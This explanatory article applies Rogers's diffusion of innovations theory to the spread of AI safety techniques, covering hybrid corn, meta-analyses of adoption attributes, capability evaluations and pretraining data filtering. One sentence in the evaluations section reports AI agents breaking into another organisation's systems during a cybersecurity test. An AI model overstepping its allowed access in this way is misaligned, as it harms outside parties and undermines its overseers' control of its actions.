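# Diffusion of innovations theory and the adoption of AI safety techniques

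## What does it mean for an AI safety technique to spread?

Diffusion of innovations is a social science theory of how new ideas, practices and objects spread through a population, and why some spread within a few years while others take decades or stall. The American sociologist Everett Rogers gave the theory its standard form in *Diffusion of Innovations*, which he first published in 1962 and revised four times. In the last edition, Rogers (2003) counted more than 5,200 studies, on populations as different as Iowa farmers, doctors and Korean villagers. The companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models are also a population, and some of the new ideas people bring to them are safety techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as its developer intends or for limiting the harm when it does not.

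Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, became standard practice at nearly every large developer within a few years. Most other safety techniques have not spread this widely. In debate, for example, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, and in unlearning, engineers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers have published encouraging results on both, but neither has become routine across the industry.

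Good results have often failed to spread a safety measure, so even if RLHF works better, that may not fully explain its adoption. Rogers gives the example of scurvy. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave the sailors on one of his four ships three teaspoons of lemon juice a day, and they stayed healthy. On the other three ships, 110 of 278 men had died of scurvy by halfway through the voyage. A naval physician, James Lind, produced further evidence for citrus fruit in 1747, but the British Navy didn't adopt it until 1795, and the merchant fleet not until 1865. To explain the delay, Rogers points to rival remedies, each with its own champions, and to Lind's modest standing in naval medicine. General conservatism can't explain it, because the navy readily accepted new ships and guns.

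Researchers have seldom tested diffusion theory on AI safety techniques, and no published study appears to have tested the whole theory on them. Applying it to AI developers therefore means reasoning largely by analogy from populations that researchers know much better. Rogers himself told a university class in 1996 that predicting an innovation's diffusion is much harder than studying it afterwards, according to Singhal and Law (1997), in *A Research Agenda for Diffusion of Innovations Scholars in the 21st Century*.

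### Hybrid corn in Iowa

The study that set the pattern for diffusion research was about hybrid seed corn. Iowa farmers used to save seed from their best-looking corn plants and sow it the following year. From 1928 they could buy hybrid seed instead, and both seed companies and the state's agricultural advisers promoted it heavily. According to Rogers (1983), in the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, hybrid corn yielded about 20 per cent more per acre, resisted drought better and suited mechanical pickers. But the seed lost its vigour after one generation, so a farmer who switched had to buy it again every year.

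In 1941 Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, rural sociologists at Iowa State University, studied how the seed had spread through two small communities. They asked each farmer to recall when and how he had adopted it, and collected facts about him and his farm. They published their main paper in 1943. Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* identifies the communities as Scranton and Grand Junction and gives the number of farmers as 300, while Rogers counts 259 respondents.

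Of the 259 farmers, 10 per cent had adopted hybrid corn by 1933, after five years, 40 per cent by 1936, and all but two by 1941. Ryan and Gross's bulletin on the study, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, calls the overall spread "surprisingly rapid", but notes that some farmers were using the seed ten years or more before others. Individual farmers moved slowly, taking about nine years on average from first hearing of hybrid seed to deciding to adopt it. Every respondent began by sowing it on only part of his land, usually about an acre, and the average farmer took another three or four years to plant his whole corn acreage with it.

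Farmers typically first heard of the seed from a salesman, but they most often named neighbours as the people who had convinced them. Salesmen had more influence on early adopters, and neighbours had more on late adopters. Ryan and Gross concluded that each success on a local farm gave farmers who had not yet adopted the seed a new reason to try it.

Their evidence for this was indirect. The farmers were recalling events from up to thirteen years earlier, and the interviewers never asked which other farmers had given them information. Rogers thinks they should have, since they were interviewing everyone in both places and could have mapped the whole network. Ryan and Gross showed that farmers credited their neighbours, but did not trace who influenced whom. The American Extension Service, which brings agricultural research to farmers, nevertheless concluded from the study that if advisers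 won over a few innovative farmers, the rest would follow. It was still working on that model six decades later, according to *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003).

### The terms of the theory

Rogers defines an innovation as an idea, practice or object that the potential adopter sees as new, so a ten-year-old training method is an innovation for a company that considers it for the first time. Adoption is the decision to make full use of an innovation. Diffusion is its spread over time, through communication, among the members of a social system. Here, that system is the developers and the people who move and talk between them.

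Rogers explains much of the difference between fast and slow innovations by five attributes:

- Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems to the adopter than what it replaces. Money counts, and so do convenience, satisfaction and prestige.
- Compatibility is how well it seems to fit the adopter's values, experience, needs and existing systems.
- Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use. This is the only one of the five that slows adoption as it rises.
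- Trialability is how far the adopter can try it on a small scale before committing. Hybrid seed did well here, since a farmer could sow one acre of it.
- Observability is how visible its results are to others. In California, households with solar water heaters often turned up three or four to a block, while many other blocks had none.

The evidence on how strongly each attribute predicts adoption is uneven. The word "seems" matters in these definitions because Rogers means the adopter's perceptions, not fixed properties of the innovation. His standard illustration is a public health campaign in a Peruvian village of two hundred families, where a health worker spent two years urging households to boil their drinking water and persuaded eleven. Villagers classed foods and drinks as "hot" or "cold" regardless of temperature, and by custom only sick people drank boiled water. One woman boiled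 hers because she thought of herself as sickly. Another, an outsider from the highlands who feared lowland diseases, gladly took the health worker's advice. The compatibility of boiling water therefore differed between households, even though it killed the same germs in each.

Farmers may have begun adopting hybrid corn because they expected an advantage it did not yet have. The economist Zvi Griliches, who made hybrid corn a textbook example of technological change, assumed that it had out-yielded older varieties by 15 to 20 per cent from the beginning. Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption*, checked the sources for that figure and found that none of them covered the years of early adoption. He argues that hybrid seed had no clear economic advantage when farmers planted in 1936. On his account, early adopters were responding to a campaign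 by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company. One hybrid variety then held up conspicuously well in the drought of 1936. Singhal and Law relate that Rogers remembered a neighbour's hybrid corn standing tall that summer while the corn on his father's farm shrivelled. The seed companies spent the proceeds of the following years' sales on research, and the resulting varieties gave later adopters the yield advantage that earlier ones had only expected.

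If Sutch is right, adoption helped create the advantage that was supposed to explain adoption. Similarly, a safety technique could start out clumsy and improve once engineers use it at scale. A technique may also work well in a published experiment but look unpromising to an engineer who doubts that the result will hold on her company's own models. Even if her doubt is unjustified, it affects the decision.

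When researchers plot the cumulative share of adopters against time, the line usually has the shape of a stretched S. A simple model of imitation produces this shape. Sutch credits it to the economist Edwin Mansfield, who proposed that the chance of a non-user switching depends on how many users there already are nearby. Let *a* be the share of the population that has adopted and suppose that the chance is proportional to *a*. Since only the remaining share, 1 − *a*, can still switch, adoption grows at the rate

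d*a*/d*t* = *k* · *a* · (1 − *a*),

where *k* sets the overall speed. With a tenth of the population on board the rate is 0.09*k*. At one half it peaks at 0.25*k*, and at nine tenths it is back to 0.09*k* because few people are left to persuade. Rogers places the take-off at roughly 10 to 20 per cent adoption. He links it to critical mass, the number of adopters beyond which further adoption sustains itself.

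An S-shaped adoption curve alone is poor evidence of imitation, however. Sutch cites the economic historian Paul David's warning that Mansfield's model is one of many that fit the same data. A falling price, or a law that companies comply with at different speeds, could also produce an S-curve. Anyone who found such a curve among AI developers would still have to show that the developers had been influenced by one another.

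Rogers also sorts adopters by when they adopt. He divides the bell-shaped distribution of adoption dates at the average and at set numbers of standard deviations from it. The first 2.5 per cent are innovators, the next 13.5 per cent early adopters, the next 34 per cent the early majority, another 34 per cent the late majority, and the last 16 per cent laggards. These percentages follow from the shape of the bell curve and Rogers's choice of where to divide it, not from counts of adopters. Rogers says that there are no sharp breaks between the groups and that the scheme leaves out those who never adopt.

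The classification also needs a large population. *Adopters of New Farm Ideas*, a bulletin for agricultural advisers by Bohlen, Coughenour, Rogers and colleagues, cautioned that the classification is most useful for large numbers of farmers and that the proportions may not hold in a small area. There are few frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. In a group of twelve, the innovators would amount to less than a third of one company. The percentages mean nothing at that scale, though it still makes sense to ask which developer adopted a technique first and which adopted it last.

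An opinion leader is a member of a social system whose example or advice often influences whether others adopt an innovation. Rogers finds opinion leaders mostly among the early adopters, because their peers respect them and they are only a little ahead of everyone else. Innovators adopt first, but they can have less influence because their neighbours find them odd. The health worker in Peru concentrated on women whom the village regarded as sickly or as outsiders, and nobody copied them when they began boiling water.

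Two more terms describe what can happen after adoption. Re-invention is change that adopters make to an innovation as it spreads. Rogers overlooked it at first. In 1954 he interviewed an Iowa farmer who explained at length the unusual ways he used a new weed spray, and Rogers just ticked the box marked "adopter". He later concluded that innovations spread faster and stay in use longer when adopters can adapt them. Re-invention makes it harder to compare AI companies, since two developers may use the same name for procedures that have little in common. Discontinuance is a decision to stop using an innovation after adopting it. Adopters may be disappointed with the innovation or may have found something better, so a safety technique that a company stops using has not necessarily failed.

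### Where a safety technique can enter a model

Farmers could adopt hybrid seed only when they planted, but an AI developer can adopt a safety technique at several points, and different teams usually control them.

Work on a frontier model begins with pretraining. Engineers train a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers can apply a safety technique at this stage by choosing which documents to include. For example, they might remove detailed material on biological weapons so that the model never learns it.

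A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to follow them and to behave as its developer intends. Engineers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then have it generate its own answers and reinforce those that people, other models or automatic checks score highly. Post-training includes RLHF and most of the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

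Testing runs alongside training and intensifies before release. Staff and outside evaluators test whether the model could help with dangerous tasks such as a cyberattack, and try to provoke it into misbehaving. Some also examine the activity inside the network for signs of problems that its answers don't reveal. Techniques at this stage produce information without changing the model, so their effect on safety depends on whether somebody acts on that information.

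At deployment, the company builds a product around the model. It can add filters that screen requests and answers, limit which tools the model can use, or restrict some abilities to users it has checked. For as long as the model is in use, people and automated systems monitor it for misuse and malfunction, block accounts, and pass what they learn to the teams training the next model.

The stage at which developers apply a safety technique affects how it looks to the people deciding whether to adopt it. Engineers can attach a filter to a finished model and remove it if customers complain. A change to pretraining commits the company to months of computing before anyone knows how the full-sized model will turn out.

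Each of these measures can also carry an alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model safer. Suppose a filter adds 5 per cent to the computing cost of every answer, wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand and delays the release by two weeks. The tax includes all three. In Rogers's terms, the tax reduces the filter's relative advantage. Its effect on adoption depends on how large the company's decision-makers believe it is, which may differ from its actual size. If a technique makes a model more useful as well as safer, the tax can be zero or negative.

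### Four meanings of "adopted"

Rogers defines adoption as full use, which is easy to apply to a farmer with hybrid corn in every field. But when people say that an AI company has adopted a safety technique, they may mean any of four things, some of which outsiders can check much more easily than others.

| What the company has done | What that involves | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
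| Published on the technique | Some of its researchers have studied the technique, perhaps only on small models | The paper and sometimes the code, which may give no clue to what the product teams do |
| Tried it | Engineers have tested it on a model that the company might release | Very little, since companies have few reasons to report trials that led nowhere |
| Used it in one released model | The technique shaped that model or the safeguards around it | A statement in the model's documentation, if the company makes one; tests of the model's behaviour, which seldom reveal the method behind it |
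| Used it in every release | The technique is a routine step that teams carry out without a fresh decision | Consistent statements across several releases, where a gap may mean that the company dropped the technique or that nobody mentioned it |

Use in every release is closest to adoption in Rogers's sense, and trying a technique resembles a farmer planting a single acre. Publication has no real counterpart in the Iowa study, because farmers did not write papers about seed. It is also the most visible of the four, so people easily mistake it for the others in public argument. This can mislead them, because a company may publish on a technique that it never puts into a product, or rely for years on one that it keeps secret for commercial or security reasons.

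The corn figures suggest how much the choice of measure matters. In Ryan and Gross's two communities, 40 per cent of farmers had adopted hybrid seed by 1936. Griliches counted acreage instead of farmers, and his figures, as reported by Sutch, show hybrids reaching only 10 per cent of Iowa's corn land that year. The two communities may have been ahead of the state as a whole, but part of the gap probably comes from farmers who had adopted hybrid seed and were still growing the old corn on most of their land. Someone studying AI could similarly reach very different conclusions about how far a technique has spread, depending on whether they count the companies that have ever used it or measure the share of released models in which it is present.

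Either count would be hard to make because most safety techniques consist almost entirely of information, such as a training recipe, a set of test questions or a few thousand lines of code. Rogers observes that innovations of this kind are difficult for researchers to trace, and that their low observability also slows their adoption. An Iowa farmer who was undecided about hybrid seed could look at the corn in his neighbour's field. An AI developer's own staff know what went into a model, and outside evaluators may learn some of it if the company gives them access, but competitors mostly have to rely on publications, rumour and the people they hire from one another.

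## Which features of an innovation predict whether it is adopted?

Researchers have tested Rogers's five attributes in hundreds of surveys, mostly of people and firms deciding whether to adopt information technology. Several teams have pooled these surveys in meta-analyses, and the results support Rogers best on two attributes. People are more likely to adopt an innovation, or at least say they will, if they think it has a relative advantage and is compatible with how they work. Results for complexity vary a lot between settings, and far fewer studies have tested trialability and observability.

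Almost all of these surveys compare people's opinions of a single innovation, so they help explain why one firm adopts a program and another doesn't. They are much less useful for explaining why RLHF became routine at AI developers while debate did not.

### Counting signs

The later meta-analyses all build on *Innovation characteristics and innovation adoption-implementation* (Tornatzky and Klein, 1982), a review of 75 articles. Tornatzky and Klein concluded that compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent links with adoption. But few of the articles reported usable statistics. Only seven of the 21 studies of complexity did, for example.

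Tornatzky and Klein counted how many studies found a positive correlation with adoption and how many found a negative one, rather than averaging the strength of the correlations. They then calculated how likely such a lopsided count would be if each sign were decided by a coin toss. Weigel, Hazen and colleagues (2014) give the figures in *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems*. All five usable studies of relative advantage found a positive correlation. The probability of that happening by chance is (1/2)⁵, or about .031, which is below the conventional threshold of .05. For complexity, six of the seven correlations were negative. The probability of at least six heads in seven tosses is 8/128, or about .062, which is slightly above the threshold. Compatibility had thirteen studies and a probability of .046, which matches the probability of at least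 ten heads in thirteen tosses.

This test treats correlations of .02 and .60 as equal evidence and ignores how many people each study surveyed. Tornatzky and Klein had too little data on trialability and observability to run the test, so their review left the importance of these two attributes open. Later authors have sometimes read this as a negative result. For example, Chauhan, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Intention to use and Adoption of IT Innovations in Organizations*, cite the review among works arguing that trialability has no significant effect.

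### Pooling correlations

A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Weigel and colleagues averaged the correlations themselves. They began with 964 works that cited Tornatzky and Klein, and kept the 58 that studied an information technology and reported the necessary numbers. The technologies included mobile banking, online tax returns and software for managing whole companies. They gave larger surveys more weight in the average.

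Vagnani and Volpe (2017), in *Innovation attributes and managers' decisions about the adoption of innovations in organizations*, pooled 165 studies published between 1995 and 2015. They included only adoption by organisations, which makes their results more relevant to AI companies than those of Weigel and colleagues, who mixed consumers with managers. Vagnani and Volpe also corrected for unreliable questionnaires, which raised most of the figures a little, for instance from .34 to .39 for relative advantage.

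Squaring the correlation between an attribute and adoption gives the share of the variance in adoption that is associated with the attribute. A correlation of .42, for example, corresponds to about 18 per cent of the variance.

| Attribute, as the adopter sees it | Weigel and colleagues: correlation with adoption | Share of variance | Vagnani and Volpe: correlation with adoption | Share of variance |
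|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | .42 | 18% | .39 | 15% |
| Compatibility | .43 | 18% | .36 | 13% |
| Complexity | −.28 | 8% | −.33 | 11% |
| Observability | .38 | 14% | .30 | 9% |
| Trialability | .32 | 10% | .11 | 1% |

The shares in each column should not be added together, because the attributes overlap. Managers who see a large advantage in a technology also tend to find it compatible (the correlation is .47 in Vagnani and Volpe's data). A single regression that uses all five of their average correlations, along with the correlations among the attributes, gives a combined share of about 23 per cent, of which relative advantage, compatibility and complexity account for 22 points.

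More than three quarters of the variance remains unexplained, but relative advantage alone explains 15 per cent, which is still useful. Suppose that 200 firms consider a program, half think it offers a large advantage, and half adopt it. With a correlation of .39, about 70 of the 100 firms that see a large advantage would adopt it, compared with about 30 of the other 100.

Some of the unexplained variance may come from features that researchers rarely ask about. In *Innovation Adoption Attributes* (2014), Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams looked for 28 attributes beyond Rogers's five in 129 publications. Seventeen of the attributes, including profitability, reliability and saving of time, did not appear in any of the publications. Questions about relative advantage may capture some of these attributes, but they can't show whether an adopter cared about money, speed or something else. This matters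 for safety techniques because an engineer could think that a technique makes a model much safer but the product worse.

Vagnani and Volpe found that the decision maker's attitude towards adopting an innovation predicted adoption better than any of the five attributes. Its correlation with adoption was .54, which corresponds to 29 per cent of the variance. When they held attitude constant, the correlation for relative advantage fell from .39 to .16, and the correlations for compatibility and complexity also fell by more than half. They conclude that the attributes affect adoption partly through attitude, so that a manager who sees an advantage comes to favour the technology and then adopts it. But the correlations would be much the same if managers who already liked a technology rated it highly on every attribute. The link between attitude and adoption is also not very informative, because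 it shows only that managers tend to adopt what they think they should adopt.

### Complexity, trialability and observability

Weigel and colleagues report two ranges around each average correlation. The 95 per cent confidence interval shows how precisely they have estimated the average. For complexity it runs from −.54 to −.03, so they can be fairly sure that complexity discourages adoption on average. The 80 per cent credibility interval shows how much the true correlation varies between settings. For complexity it runs from −.60 to .04. On their estimates, complexity makes no difference or goes with more adoption in roughly one setting in ten.

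The average of −.28 is therefore a poor guide to any particular case. Simplifying a safety tool might remove the main obstacle to its use, or it might hardly matter to the people its engineers want to persuade. The intervals for the other four attributes stay above zero but are also wide. The interval for relative advantage runs from .15 to .69, which corresponds to 2 to 48 per cent of the variance.

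Chauhan and colleagues found one possible source of the variation. They pooled only 30 papers, but they separated organisations' intentions to use a technology from actual adoption, which most reviews combine. Complexity had a correlation of −.315 with intention but .018 with adoption (18 studies, about 3,000 respondents), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that organisations tolerate a difficult technology if its advantages are large enough, and that businesses have come to regard complexity as normal. Results also varied across the 18 studies far more than chance would explain, so the average probably combines some clearly negative results with some clearly positive ones. If AI developers behave in the same way, a survey of the techniques their engineers plan to use would overstate how much simplicity affects adoption.

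Relative advantage showed the opposite pattern, correlating at .31 with intention and .46 with adoption. The intention figure comes from only five studies, so the difference may not mean much.

The average correlation for trialability differs considerably between the two large meta-analyses, at .32 and .11. Both averages come from few results. Weigel and colleagues' review had 11 correlations for trialability, and Vagnani and Volpe's had 20, compared with 153 for relative advantage. The mixture of consumers and firms in the first review may account for some of the gap, since a person can try out a banking app in an evening, but a company cannot easily try out a new accounting system and then go back to the old one.

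Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams (2014), in *Rogers' Innovation Adoption Attributes*, reviewed 226 publications from 1996 to 2011 and reached a more negative conclusion about both trialability and observability. They averaged the p-values in the studies that reported them, and the averages were significant for the other three attributes but not for these two. This is weak evidence, because a p-value depends on sample size as well as the strength of the effect, so an average of p-values doesn't measure how much an attribute matters. Also, fewer than one in twenty of the publications on trialability or observability reported usable statistics.

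Their review is more helpful on why researchers had so little to report. Some left out trialability because nobody could try the innovation in parts, as in an Egyptian study of ISO 9000, a set of quality management standards that a firm has to introduce as a whole. Researchers studying internet banking left out observability because banking is private. Others objected that observability combines how visible an innovation is with how easily people can demonstrate its results. An AI safety technique could score very differently on the two. Customers might never notice that a developer had changed its training data, while the developer's engineers could show the effect on a test within an hour.

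### How the surveys could mislead

As well as pooling results, Tornatzky and Klein set out seven criteria for an ideal study of attributes. Among other things, researchers would ask for people's opinions before the adoption decision, follow implementation and cover several innovations at once. Three decades later, Kapoor and colleagues found that the field met three of these criteria. Most studies used quantitative data, asked about more than one attribute and looked at organisations. But 78 per cent of the studies that covered relative advantage measured opinions after the decision, and more than 85 per cent of all studies dealt with a single innovation.

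When people are asked about an innovation after adopting it, it is hard to tell whether their opinion of it led to the adoption or resulted from it. Staff who have used a system for two years may call it simple because they have had so much practice. A manager who has spent a large part of the budget on it has reasons to call it a great improvement. Nearly all the studies in Vagnani and Volpe's review collected their data at a single point in time, and hardly any checked whether adoption had influenced opinions.

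Many of the surveys recorded what managers intended to do or expected to happen, rather than whether they adopted the innovation. Only about 31 per cent of the organisations in Vagnani and Volpe's sample had already adopted the innovation being studied. This doesn't seem to have distorted the overall result for attitude, which had a correlation of .53 in studies of intentions and expectations and .55 in studies of adoption. But when Vagnani and Volpe separated intentions from expectations, managers' attitudes had a correlation of .71 with what they said they intended to do and only .45 with what they thought would happen. Managers can ignore budgets, colleagues and other obstacles when they say what they intend, but have to allow for them when they predict what will happen.

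In many studies the same person also rated both the innovation and the likelihood of adopting it, often on the same kind of scale. Some people habitually tick the higher boxes, which creates a correlation between the two ratings even if nothing else links them. Vagnani and Volpe found that attitude and adoption correlated at .61 when researchers used the same format for both questions and at .46 when the formats differed, a fall in shared variance from 37 to 21 per cent. They made the same comparison for social pressure, and ratings of an innovation's attributes are open to the same inflation.

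The organisations also differ from AI companies. Their median size was 100 employees, and 86 per cent of the respondents were top managers. Vagnani and Volpe found no significant difference between smaller and larger firms in how strongly managers' attitudes predicted adoption, even when they set the cutoff at 250 or 500 employees. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't extend to a company that trains frontier models, where several teams may have a say in whether a technique goes into a product.

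Despite these faults, publication bias is unlikely to explain the correlations. Vagnani and Volpe estimate that it would take 184,144 unpublished studies with null results to eliminate the correlation for relative advantage. It is less clear how much the attributes influence decisions, but the influence is probably smaller than the table suggests.

### Do the same attributes matter everywhere?

In 1976 the political scientists George Downs and Lawrence Mohr gave a reason to distrust all averages of this kind. According to Vagnani and Volpe's summary, they argued that an innovation's attributes and an organisation's characteristics depend on each other, so researchers shouldn't expect the same link between an attribute and adoption across a wide range of organisations.

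Suppose a new safety test occupies twenty engineers for a month. A company with two thousand engineers may find this expensive but still run the test, because the cost is too small to affect its plans. For a company with forty engineers, cost may determine whether it runs the test at all. A survey of large companies would show almost no link between perceived cost and adoption, while a survey of small ones would show a strong link. Averaging the two would give a moderate correlation that describes neither group. The same could happen with different innovations in one company, if cost determines whether it runs optional tests but not whether it runs those that a customer demands.

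The meta-analyses give Downs and Mohr a good deal of support. In Vagnani and Volpe's data, sampling error accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation between studies in the correlation for relative advantage. The rest must come from real differences between settings or from differences in method. Chauhan and colleagues found that compatibility predicted the intention to use new products, with a correlation of .48, but not significantly the intention to use new services. Vagnani and Volpe cite a study in which firms that saw greater benefits in a technology were less likely to adopt it.

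Such reversals are rare for relative advantage, however. All 32 correlations that Weigel and colleagues collected for it were positive. Downs and Mohr seem to be right that the strength of an attribute's influence varies from place to place, and for complexity the direction varies too, but the direction for relative advantage is one of the more dependable results in the field. It is reasonable to expect AI developers to favour techniques they see as advantageous, but not to assume that advantage counts for 15 per cent of their decisions or for more than compatibility.

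### Comparing adopters and comparing innovations

In the typical study in these reviews, researchers look at a single innovation and compare firms or people to see whether those with a better opinion of it are more likely to adopt it. Only 5 per cent of the studies in Vagnani and Volpe's review covered more than one technology. But to explain why some safety techniques have spread further than others, researchers would have to compare techniques, using data on how developers see each one and how many of them use it.

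A feature that predicts which developers adopt a technique may not predict which techniques spread furthest. Suppose ten developers rate two techniques for ease of use on a scale from 1 to 10. Eight adopt technique A and give it a 4, while the two that reject it give it a 1. Three adopt technique B and give it a 9, while the seven that reject it give it a 6. For each technique, the developers that find it easier are the ones that adopt it, so a researcher surveying them about either one would conclude that ease of use encourages adoption. But all ten find A harder to use than B, and A has spread much further, perhaps because it makes the product better, which the survey didn't measure.

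An attribute can strongly affect which of several innovations is adopted, yet show no correlation with adoption in a study of just one. Filters, for example, are much easier to try out than changes to pretraining, which might be a large part of why they were easier to adopt. But if researchers asked developers only about filters, every developer would rate them highly for trialability, and ratings that don't vary can't correlate with adoption. The low figure of .11 for trialability in organisations may have a similar explanation, since firms considering the same software usually have much the same opportunity to test it. So that figure is not a good reason to dismiss trialability when comparing safety techniques.

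Rogers makes a much stronger claim for the attributes than any of the meta-analyses. According to Legal Evolution (2017), a publication about innovation in the legal industry, he reports that the five attributes explain between 49 and 87 per cent of the variance in the rate of adoption. This range measures something different from the 23 per cent that Vagnani and Volpe's correlations imply, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict. The rate of adoption is the speed at which an innovation spreads through a population. Each innovation has one rate, so explaining differences in the rate means comparing innovations. Researchers who do this usually average many people's opinions of each innovation, which cancels out much of the individual disagreement that keeps correlations low in surveys of adopters.

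Rogers's range therefore addresses the question that matters for AI safety techniques, but its value depends on how many innovations the researchers compared. A regression with several explanatory variables will seem to explain some of the variance even if the variables are pure noise. With *k* variables and *n* innovations, the expected share is

*k* / (*n* − 1).

Five attributes with no real relation to adoption would, on average, appear to explain 50 per cent of the variance among 11 innovations, 25 per cent among 21, and 5 per cent among 101. A result of 49 per cent is therefore no better than chance in a study of eleven innovations, though it would be impressive in a study of a hundred.

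Even a study that compares enough innovations could mistake the effects of promotion for the effects of the innovations' attributes. The US Department of Agriculture and the seed companies promoted hybrid corn, for example. If promoters put most effort into innovations that already look advantageous, the study will overstate how much the advantage itself increases adoption.

To test this directly on AI, researchers could ask engineers at each developer to rate perhaps twenty or thirty safety techniques on the five attributes, then count some years later how many developers used each technique in every release. With only a dozen developers, the results would be crude, because each developer would change a technique's adoption rate by about eight percentage points. The companies would have to disclose which techniques they use. Researchers would also have to collect the ratings before the outcome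 was known, which rules out RLHF, because engineers already know that it has spread.

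## Why are some safety techniques easier to adopt than others?

Even without a proper test of Rogers's attributes on AI developers, we can use what researchers and companies have documented about a few safety techniques to see whether the attributes fit what happened. *Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS* (Bertrand, 2004) does something similar for measures that prevent HIV transmission.

Developers have adopted the four techniques discussed here to very different degrees. Leading developers routinely test new models for dangerous capabilities. Several filter hazardous material out of their pretraining data, but say little about how they do it. Sparse autoencoders help researchers interpret a model's internal activity. Anthropic uses them when it audits models before release, while Google DeepMind has cut back its research on them. No frontier developer appears to have released a general-purpose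 model with a formal safety guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that the model will not do certain harmful things.

Differences in trialability and compatibility seem to explain much of why some safety techniques are easier to adopt than others. A developer can run an evaluation on a finished model without changing it, but must train a model on filtered data to find out what the filter does.

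### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it. The simplest kind is a multiple-choice exam such as WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25 per cent. Exams like this are easy to run, but a model can beat that score without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46 per cent.

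Developers also give models realistic tasks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the flaws during training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its frontier safety framework.

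Human uplift trials take more work because they measure how much a model helps real people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Of the seven developers that the institute compared in July 2025, only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

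Evaluations in general are much more common than uplift trials. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, reports assessments of weapons-related knowledge, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. But developers differ in how much they disclose. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Meta mentioned expert-designed tests of its Llama 4 model without explaining their methods or scope.

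Some developers have changed their plans because of what evaluations found. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Anthropic released one powerful model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only a few trusted partners can use it.

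Developers seldom publish what evaluations cost. The delay to Astra was probably expensive, though it resulted from what the tests found rather than from running them. Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate research and development no longer distinguish between stronger and weaker models. Tests can also cause harm. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another organisation's systems, and OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks.

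Running an evaluation well is also harder than just running one. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the most harm people could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. A test on biology protocols had been overestimating performance, so OpenAI switched to a corrected version and retested every model.

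### Filtering pretraining data

The idea behind filtering is that a model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues searched every document for terms such as "pathogen". They kept the documents with too few of these terms to raise concern, which made up more than 91 per cent of the total. In one version of the filter, they discarded all the others. In another, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored those it labelled harmless. The classifier used 0.83 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

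The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch. On one version of the WMDP-Bio questions, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not noticeably decline. The researchers also tried to undo the protection by training the models on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of hazardous biology text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. This resistance matters most for models with downloadable weights, because developers can't stop other people from retraining them.

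Filtering didn't stop the models from using hazardous information that someone put in the prompt, so a model with a search tool could still find and use what the filter had removed. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with hazardous information in the prompt. O'Brien later worried that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering".

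*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports a smaller effect. Filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on questions about weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the model's margin over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 points. Scores on ordinary science, prose and code did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model was only slightly better than chance, so the result is weak evidence about models that know much more.

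*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities worth measuring. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, but the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

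Errors and lost knowledge may be much bigger obstacles to filtering training data than the computing power it requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of filtering mistakes and damage to the quality of the data, and says that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. The computing power a filter needs depends mostly on how much text it has to check, while the power needed to train on the same text also rises with the size of the model. The same filter therefore takes up a smaller share of the total computing power for larger models.

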